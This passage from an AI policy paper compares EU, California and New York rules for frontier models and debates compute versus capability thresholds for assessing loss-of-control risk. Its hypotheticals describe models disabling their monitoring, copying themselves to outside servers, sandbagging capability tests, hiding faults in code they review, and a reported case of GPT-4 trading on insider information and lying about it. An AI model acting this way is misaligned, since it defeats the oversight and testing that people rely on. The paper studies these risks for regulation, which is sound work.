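| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a Framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
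| Send the state summaries of assessments of internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Yes, up to $1 million each |

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has no duty under SB 53 to assess its model. Its transparency report only has to give the developer's website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The statute sets no fine for failing to publish the report.

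The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Revenue is an odd way to identify these companies, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model as large as any competitor's and stay in the group with lighter duties.

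### Catastrophic risk and evading control

Everything in the assessment stage depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

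- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item brings loss of control into the law. The word "evading" suggests a model that gets around people, so the item covers active loss of control and largely leaves out the passive kind, in which people gradually hand over decisions. The single-incident rule narrows the item further. If an agent evaded its users on two unrelated occasions and did $600 million of damage each time, neither incident would meet the damage threshold.

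The definition includes both evading control and causing harm. If Kestrel switched off its monitoring during maintenance work on a hospital network, and the resulting failure seriously injured 60 patients, the incident would qualify. If Kestrel only copied itself to an outside server, it would have evaded control without causing a catastrophe. Larkfield would still have reason to consider the second case in its assessment, because the definition covers a foreseeable risk of harm and an escaped copy could do harm later.

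SB 53's $1 billion figure is close to the roughly $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues suggest as the lower limit for loss of control, but it excludes falls in share value. A model that evaded control and cut a company's market value by $5 billion, but caused no other damage, would not meet SB 53's test.

### What a large developer has to publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a Framework. The statute lists ten topics for it. Several concern the assessment itself, including how the developer:

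- sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations based on the results;
- reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight.

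The other topics include cybersecurity for unreleased model parameters, incident response, internal governance and the use of recognised standards. The thresholds apply to capabilities, as the EU Code's risk tiers do. The statute never requires a developer to measure a model's disposition, although a developer would struggle to say anything useful about models circumventing oversight without considering what they tend to do.

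The developer must review its Framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not prohibit changes that weaken a threshold.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, its transparency report must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its Framework, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can include all this in its usual model card. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

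SB 53 requires a much less detailed record than the EU's Model Report. Larkfield doesn't have to give the state the detailed results, the samples of Kestrel's outputs or its full reasoning for going ahead. The public gets a summary, and so does the state's Office of Emergency Services in the case of internal use.

The ban on false statements makes these summaries more valuable. If Larkfield's tests showed Kestrel switching off its monitor in 3% of runs, Larkfield could not publish a statement that Kestrel never interferes with oversight. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in interpreting a difficult test would probably be safe. However, the ban gives Larkfield no reason to run the test.

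### How much assessment the law requires

In SB 53, the duty to assess a model for loss of control comes from several provisions together, not from a single sentence ordering developers to test for it. The statute defines a Framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no method of assessment would not qualify. The developer must comply with its Framework and publish a summary of the assessments it made under it.

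A large frontier developer must therefore have a method, publish it and follow it. The statute doesn't require any particular test, and it sets no minimum sample, elicitation standard, safety margin or level of risk that a developer must treat as unacceptable. The EU Code also leaves many numbers to the company, but it requires state-of-the-art evaluations, outside evaluators in most cases, and a halt if the company finds the risk unacceptable.

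Suppose Larkfield writes the least demanding Framework it thinks it can defend. A model reaches the loss-of-control threshold if it completes all 40 self-copying tasks without help on its first attempt. Larkfield's own staff will run the tasks once before each release, with ordinary prompts, and will consult outsiders when management thinks it useful. If a model reaches the threshold, the chief executive will review the safeguards and decide what to do.

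Kestrel completes 31 of the 40. Larkfield releases it and reports that it assessed Kestrel under its Framework, that Kestrel did not reach the threshold, and that no third party took part. All of this appears lawful under the text of SB 53. Kestrel would have been well over the limit of 20 under the tiers in the earlier EU example.

Larkfield could not skip the tests it had promised or omit any of the ten topics. It also could not claim that Kestrel is unable to copy itself, given the 31 successes. It would have to publish the weak threshold where journalists, customers and rival companies could see it. A court might decide that a document is too empty to count as a Framework, but the statute gives little guidance on how to judge that.

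The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If Larkfield promises two outside teams 20 business days of testing and gives them only ten, it has violated the law. If it promises "appropriate testing", it complies whether the teams get 20 days or ten. The legislature presumably accepted this problem in order to leave the method to companies, which know more about their models than the state does.

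### A dispute over OpenAI's Framework

The first public dispute of this kind began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

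OpenAI replied that the group had misread the document, but conceded that the document's wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, a model needs these safeguards only when it has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. Fortune noted that OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

Both sides were arguing about what OpenAI had promised, which is the relevant question under SB 53. The legal claim would depend less on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous than on whether "high" risk alone activated the safeguards. The good-faith exception would not settle the dispute, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the Framework. In July, experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, according to Fortune.

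Companies' Frameworks also differ in when they treat loss of control as a concern. In the OpenAI case, the safeguards depended on a model's hacking ability. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had separate warning levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight unnoticed. A model that was stealthy but mediocre at hacking could therefore have reached a Google DeepMind warning level without reaching OpenAI's cybersecurity level. SB 53 permits both approaches.

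Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In November 2026, the attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A developer can face such allegations even if it has fully followed its Framework, because SB 53 leaves the developer's duties under other laws in place.

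The penalty is small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect such a company's decision about a release, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

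### New York's version

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows it closely, though the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

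Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Five violations could cost a developer $5 million in California and $13 million in New York, down from $130 million under the original New York bill.

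The two states now have the same compute threshold, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten Framework topics. They differ mostly in how they supervise developers. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a Framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's statute requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording would make Larkfield's thin Framework harder to defend, particularly its vague sentence about consulting outsiders. But it would not make the developer's tests stronger, because a developer could describe a weak test in great detail.

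New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Registration resembles a licence, but it doesn't require a developer to show that its model is safe.

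The more important difference may be the power to write rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including that developers send it their Frameworks. California's agency has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's office could use its power to demand fuller accounts of how companies test for loss of control. A rule prescribing a particular test would have a weaker legal basis, because the act refers to additional reporting and publication but not additional testing.

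New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely heavily on what developers choose to put in their summaries.

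### Proposals to strengthen or override the state laws

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, whereas the European Commission can itself change the EU's threshold.

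OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked for a stronger version in August 2026, Fortune reported. The company wanted a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, California passed two laws on AI auditing. One requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The other sets criteria for independent verification organisations. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate who may audit but don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

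At the end of October 2026, New York lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which would go much further than the state's current act. It would cover frontier-model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), this would bring in well-funded companies that haven't yet released a product, which a revenue test misses. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' risk assessments, giving New York the kind of assessment stage it now lacks. The state could also limit the compute that developers use for training.

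A December 2025 executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

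Congress has considered overriding state AI laws more than once. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to start in January.

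| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Who is bound | Provider of the model | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| What is assessed | Systemic risks; under the Code, always including loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including a model evading control, by the developer's own method | Same as California, with the method described "in detail" |
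| By whom | Provider; under the Code, also outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer, which must describe how it uses third parties | Same as California |
| Consequence | Code signatories must not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Large developers must follow their own Framework; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Same duty; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
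| Status in December 2026 | In force; AI Office enforcing since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

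## The case for using compute as a filter and nothing more

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but agree that training compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that a first filter has to serve several purposes at once, and that a measure closer to the danger would serve most of them worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, similarly treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

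### What a first filter needs

Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. These are their ratings for compute and its three most obvious rivals:

| Property | Training compute | Capability evaluations, including benchmarks | Number of users | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
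| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Outside verification | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with developer's costs | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |

Compute's biggest weakness as a filter is its correlation with risk, which seems to be the property that matters most. Risk estimates correlate best with risk because they try to assess directly how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But there is little historical data on general-purpose models and a huge number of possible scenarios, so an estimate takes a lot of expert work and can still miss something important. A filter has to be applied to every model, including the harmless ones, and that would be too much work with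 risk estimates.

The number of users is easy to count, and it tracks accidents and some misuse. Heim and Koessler point out that it may not track risks from misaligned models, or any risk that arises before release. That nearly rules it out as a filter for loss of control, because a model used only by its developer's engineers has no public users but may already have access to the company's computing cluster.

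Regulators can select models by compute earlier than by capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but notes that developers often discover capabilities only after training, or even after release. Developers can try to forecast capabilities, but forecasters disagree widely. They know a model's training compute at the planning stage, early enough to protect its parameters from theft during training.

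Outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. If Larkfield rented the 20,000 chips for Heron's 53 days of pre-training, its bill would show about 25 million chip-hours. At the chips' full rated speed, that would be 9×10^25 FLOP. The cloud company may not know what share of that speed Larkfield reached, but a share of 30% to 50% would put the total between 2.7×10^25 and 4.5×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Checking a capability score would require access to Heron and agreement on how to test it.

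This method works for declared training runs, but it is much harder to find undeclared runs or runs that a developer has split among several cloud companies.

### Who could cheat

A developer can train its model to fail a benchmark while keeping the underlying ability, but cutting training compute will usually leave it with a weaker model, which is what the regulator would want anyway. Developers can still get around a compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions creative accounting, outsourcing part of the work and moving to data centres in less regulated countries. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but critics reply that the effect on the threshold is the same. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* stresses that developers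 have a reason to reduce compute even without regulation, because it costs money.

If the first filter were a capability test, a deceptive model might also cheat by failing it on purpose, known as sandbagging, and so never reach the second stage. The filter would then tend to miss the models that a loss-of-control rule is meant to find. A model cannot change the number of operations used to train it, which is probably the best reason to prefer compute as the filter for this risk. Heim and Koessler mention sandbagging by deceptive models only in passing, and this argument deserves more weight than they give it.

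### Sparing small developers

Large training runs are expensive, so a high compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to test their models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the critics' alternative fails because, without a cheap filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that could be expected to pose no such risk, at a cost many start-ups could not bear.

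The protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI chip compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $13 million in 2029. California's revenue test addresses this problem, though crudely.

### What the threshold may decide

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to identify models that might be dangerous and to make the developers of those models spend enough on finding out whether they are. Compute alone can therefore determine which models require notification, evaluations and risk assessments. Safeguards should depend on what the assessment finds, and for now Heim and Koessler would choose them mainly by using capability thresholds.

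They allow some precautions before the test results are in, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. When Heron crosses the threshold, for example, Larkfield might have to guard Heron's parameters closely. If tests then showed that Heron could not complete even one step of copying itself to another server, and found nothing else of concern, Larkfield could relax that protection. If Heron completed 17 of the 40 full self-copying tasks, Larkfield would have to keep the protection and perhaps add separate monitoring. Another model trained with the same compute could end up with quite different safeguards.

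The EU's rules mostly fit this scheme. Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider above the compute threshold to reduce risks and secure its model, so compute appears to determine the safeguards. But the Code of Practice's risk tiers now roughly vary those measures according to test results, as Heim and Koessler hoped in 2024. They also welcomed the provider's right to contest its model's classification, which they understood as a way out for any model that evaluations showed to be harmless. The Commission now reads that right more narrowly.

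### Why the filter can ignore disposition

On the filter view, the compute threshold only has to select models capable enough for a bad disposition to matter. Assessors then have to find any such disposition in the second stage, so it doesn't matter that compute tells them almost nothing about it.

Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold, and 5% of models have a dangerous disposition whatever their size. Then 50 models are dangerous, and one of them is above the threshold. By design, the rule exempts the other 49 from assessment. This is reasonable only if those 49 are too weak to do serious harm and the assessment can identify the dangerous model among the 20.

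The first premise is that dangerous dispositions do serious harm only in capable models, which allows for weak models that behave badly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a 2023 demonstration by Apollo Research in which GPT-4 engaged in insider trading in a simulation and then lied about it, though nobody had told it to do either. The paper puts 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, at roughly five times GPT-4's training compute. The order would therefore have missed GPT-4, while the EU's lower threshold would have selected it. Missing it would have been tolerable if GPT-4 lacked the skills to keep going once people tried to stop it.

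Active loss of control does seem to need such skills, so the premise is plausible. The premise is weakest where someone gives a mediocre model dangerous access, as with the coding agent that wiped a production database. A similar mistake in a power grid could be a disaster even if engineers regained control within minutes. For risks that come from how people use a model, Heim and Koessler would rely on separate rules on those uses, with no compute threshold. The filter view depends on someone writing those rules.

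The second premise, that the assessment can find a bad disposition, is much more doubtful, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But compute could still be used as a filter even if this premise is false. A regulator could assume that any model capable of escaping control might try to, and require safeguards for all such models, however well they behaved in tests. Nobody would then have to measure disposition, though developers of well-behaved models would pay for safeguards they didn't need.

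The fallback still needs reliable capability tests, but a model could make these tests unreliable by underperforming. If the regulator could trust neither kind of test, it would have little to rely on except the compute figure. It would then be under pressure to base safeguards on that figure, a use of compute that Heim and Koessler reject.

### When a filter becomes a label

Critics worry that regulators and the public will forget that the compute threshold is only a filter. The EU's label, "model with systemic risk", encourages this mistake because it applies before anyone has tested the model. The industry group Chamber of Progress has warned that compute-based rules could mislabel harmless systems and overlook smaller risky ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

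Even supporters of using compute only as a filter sometimes give it a further role. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat high compute, alongside other factors, as one sign that a harm was foreseeable. If Heron injured someone, its 4×10^25 FLOP would then count against Larkfield's claim that it could not have expected the injury. But a developer just below a legal threshold could use the same reasoning to argue that its lower compute gave it no cause for concern.

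Transformer replies that a threshold in a "two-stage regulatory system" restricts nothing by itself, because any restrictions follow from the test results. Heim and Koessler add that regulators impose duties on models above the threshold because they might be dangerous. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models. If the label means "not yet understood", compute is a fairly sensible basis for it, because the largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

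That answers the objection when a serious assessment follows the compute filter. The answer is less convincing in California, where a developer can choose a weak test for itself and publish a summary of the result. The state may then know little about how dangerous a model is beyond the fact that it crossed the compute threshold.

### How the argument has changed since 2024

When Heim and Koessler published their paper in August 2024, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations. Pre-training used nearly all of the compute, so they recommended counting only pre-training compute. Heim revised this advice a year later in a study for the European Commission, written with Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). They want developers to count all computation that directly contributes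 to updating a model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

Developers now use far more compute on post-training than they used to. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for the reasoning model R1 on this stage. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so the 2024 method would have missed about half of the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that even the sum of the two will become a steadily worse guide to what a model can do if reasoning training keeps producing more capability per operation than pre-training does.

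Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still consider training compute the best measure available before release. They now would use it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend reviewing the EU threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the existing threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

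*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, updated in 2025, still favours compute as the first filter, but gives a reason to keep the threshold low. Later improvements to a trained model can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, so regulators could set the threshold below the level that worries them. If that level were 10^26 operations, a tenfold margin would put the threshold at 10^25, where the EU has it now.

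After training, a model can often do better if it uses more compute on each task. Ord, who like Heim and Koessler wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute per task. But Ord thinks thresholds for training compute can stay, because the gains level off and the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

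Newer data supports using training compute as a first filter. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given amount of compute per answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

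Raising the threshold as the frontier moves creates a particular difficulty for loss of control. Transformer suggests that if tests find nothing dangerous in one generation of models, regulators can raise the threshold and concentrate on the next. This works for a danger that depends on capability alone. If the best models of one generation can't help design a bioweapon, others of similar ability probably can't either. But a model's good disposition doesn't show that equally capable models are safe, because another developer could train one that resists oversight. Regulators could therefore safely stop assessing models at a given level only if tests had shown that models at that level couldn't escape control, not merely that the tested models showed no inclination to try.

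## The case for selecting by something other than compute

Critics of compute thresholds think training compute is a poor way to choose which models to assess, as well as a poor measure of danger, and that it is becoming less useful for both purposes. Some would select models by what they can do or by what people allow them to do. Others would select companies instead of models.

### Hooker's argument: the link to risk is weak and unstable

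The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a fixed threshold works only when what it measures is stable. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, because birth weights will be much the same in ten years. But the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing, because better data, training methods and model designs all increase the performance a developer gets from each operation. Small models now often beat much larger ones.

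Hooker next argues that to justify a threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^24 or 10^26, a regulator would need to know roughly how much training compute produces dangerous abilities. Scaling laws are often a poor guide to particular abilities. Each data point is an entire trained model, so researchers often have fewer than 100 of them. Coding ability has grown fairly predictably with compute, while other abilities have grown erratically. The ability to evade oversight is harder to measure than coding ability, so forecasts of it would probably be worse.

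Those who defend compute only as a first filter can reply that a regulator can allow for bad predictions by setting the threshold lower. But as training becomes more efficient, the threshold has to keep falling, which brings in more harmless models. Hooker's argument therefore applies most strongly to a threshold that stays fixed in statute for years.

Hooker also objects that a compute count does not reflect safety training. This is a reason to abandon compute only if some other filter can detect the difference safety training makes.

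Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to the median income. With 1,000 new models a year, they would examine 50 to 100. Hooker favors this predictable workload because it would help new government institutes build their skills.

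A model's compute rank doesn't measure its risk of loss of control. If 150 of the 1,000 models could evade human control, even the 10% rule would miss at least 50 of them. If none could, regulators would still examine 100. A developer also couldn't be sure of its model's rank before seeing its competitors' models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests a simpler moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the highest-compute model so far. A developer could check this before training. But if the largest model had used 5×10^26 FLOP, Larkfield's Heron, at 4×10^25, would no longer be covered, although its capabilities would be unchanged.

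### Ball's argument: developers want to use less compute

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a different argument in Hyperdimensional in 2024. The US Dodd-Frank Act regulates banks according to their size, and banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so developers try to use less of it for the same result, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. Their methods spread through published papers and employees' knowledge. As a result, the models that can be trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable each year.

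Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow faster each year. If regulators instead keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which Ball says already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it.

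Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that a compute threshold might also lead a developer to stop training just below it and release a model with errors that further training would have corrected.

Developers want to use less compute for a given result, but they can use the compute they save to train a better model, which weakens the comparison with banks. Transformer replied in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. In later work with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball himself accepts that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today.

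A compute threshold will probably select the first model able to escape control, but it could miss a model that reaches the same ability two years later with a tenth of the compute. Regulators would have learned from the first model that this ability was possible, but they would know nothing about the second model's disposition, which also affects the danger. Ball's argument is strongest in this case, though Ball did not write it with loss of control in mind.

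### Selecting companies

In 2024 Ball wanted voluntary standards and better guidance on testing. A year later, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed selecting companies for regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

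Part of their case is that counting compute will become very complicated. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a second model with compute below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model because the first one designed its architecture? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training? A law that covers companies would need to settle where one model ends and the next begins much less often.

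Selecting by something other than compute would help address loss of control mainly by extending the law to models used inside the company. Suppose Larkfield spends $1.3 billion a year on AI research and has a small model called Wren, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. Larkfield never releases Wren, but 400 copies of it check and correct the code that trains the company's larger models. If Wren tends to hide faults to finish sooner, it could damage every model Larkfield trains. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of risk, in which a misaligned model helps build other models or monitors the company's security.

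Under their approach, Larkfield might have to report regularly on dangerous new propensities in any model it was training, storing or using. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as poor staff vetting or quietly abolishing an internal safety check. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes quarterly reports on how far a company has automated its AI research, with any material change reported within four business days. Wren's work would belong in such a report even if Larkfield released nothing that year.

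Spending is known early, since a company plans its budget before it trains a model. It is also fairly hard to disguise. A developer could split its research among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. Deciding which costs to count is harder. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave out much of their work if the rules count only the complete training run and exclude discarded branches. If Larkfield could record $400 million of its chip costs under a separate cloud business, its AI spending would fall to $900 million and the law would no longer apply.

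A company can also be dangerous without spending much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic tests of company size, such as headcount, because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Such tests would also cover big companies that are only trying out AI. A test of AI spending would exclude those big companies but still miss the small developers. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set a lower threshold, covering anyone who spent $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier.

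A company's spending is no better a guide to a model's disposition than compute is, but selecting by spending has an advantage at the assessment stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that future risks may depend less on compute than on particular training techniques, such as some forms of reinforcement learning, and an assessor who examines the whole company can look at those techniques. But a wide remit also gives the company more to report on. Larkfield could write at length about staff vetting and hardly test Wren, unless the law specified what it had to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open, and the duties they consider range from disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear plants.

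### Selecting models by capability

A capability trigger would apply the duties to a model once it passed a test. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition of frontier AI based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a broader definition, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks. For loss of control, a law might apply to any model that completes ten of the 40 self-copying tasks in the earlier examples.

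A rule that selects models by their tested abilities would measure those abilities directly, rather than estimating them from training compute. It could also select a small model that learned its abilities from a larger one. But somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law requires it to be assessed, so part of the assessment stage would move into the screening stage.

If a decent autonomy test costs $50,000, testing 1,000 new models a year would cost $50 million, while testing only the 20 above a compute threshold would cost $1 million. Regulators would probably return to compute to narrow the list cheaply. Heim and Koessler call the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided" and regard capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds.

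A cheaper, quicker screening test could miss models whose dangerous abilities appear only under careful testing. Suppose Heron completes 17 tasks when skilled testers spend weeks on it but only six with ordinary prompts. The quick test would put it below the limit of ten, so Larkfield would never be required to use skilled testers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous property triggers regulation, companies will avoid investigating and disclosing such properties. This is especially harmful while the public relies on those companies for most of its information about their models. A compute threshold doesn't create this incentive, because a company gains no legal advantage from not knowing what its model can do. A capable model could also deliberately fail a test used to select models for regulation.

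Capability triggers do worst on timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to establish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that a law can't easily impose duties on work a developer has already finished, such as choosing training data. Testing models at intervals during training would help, but the law would then need another rule for choosing which training runs to test. In favour of capability triggers, the California report notes that outsiders may be able to repeat an evaluation, while checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines.

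A trigger of this kind could at least take a model's disposition into account. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability or propensity, though they would be cautious because experts disagree about what counts as evidence. In a sensible version, the law would apply to Wren if it sabotaged its monitoring in a test, but good behaviour in the same test would not exempt a model that was already covered. Developers would still have a reason to avoid the test, because a bad result could bring their model under the law.

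### Selecting by permissions and numbers

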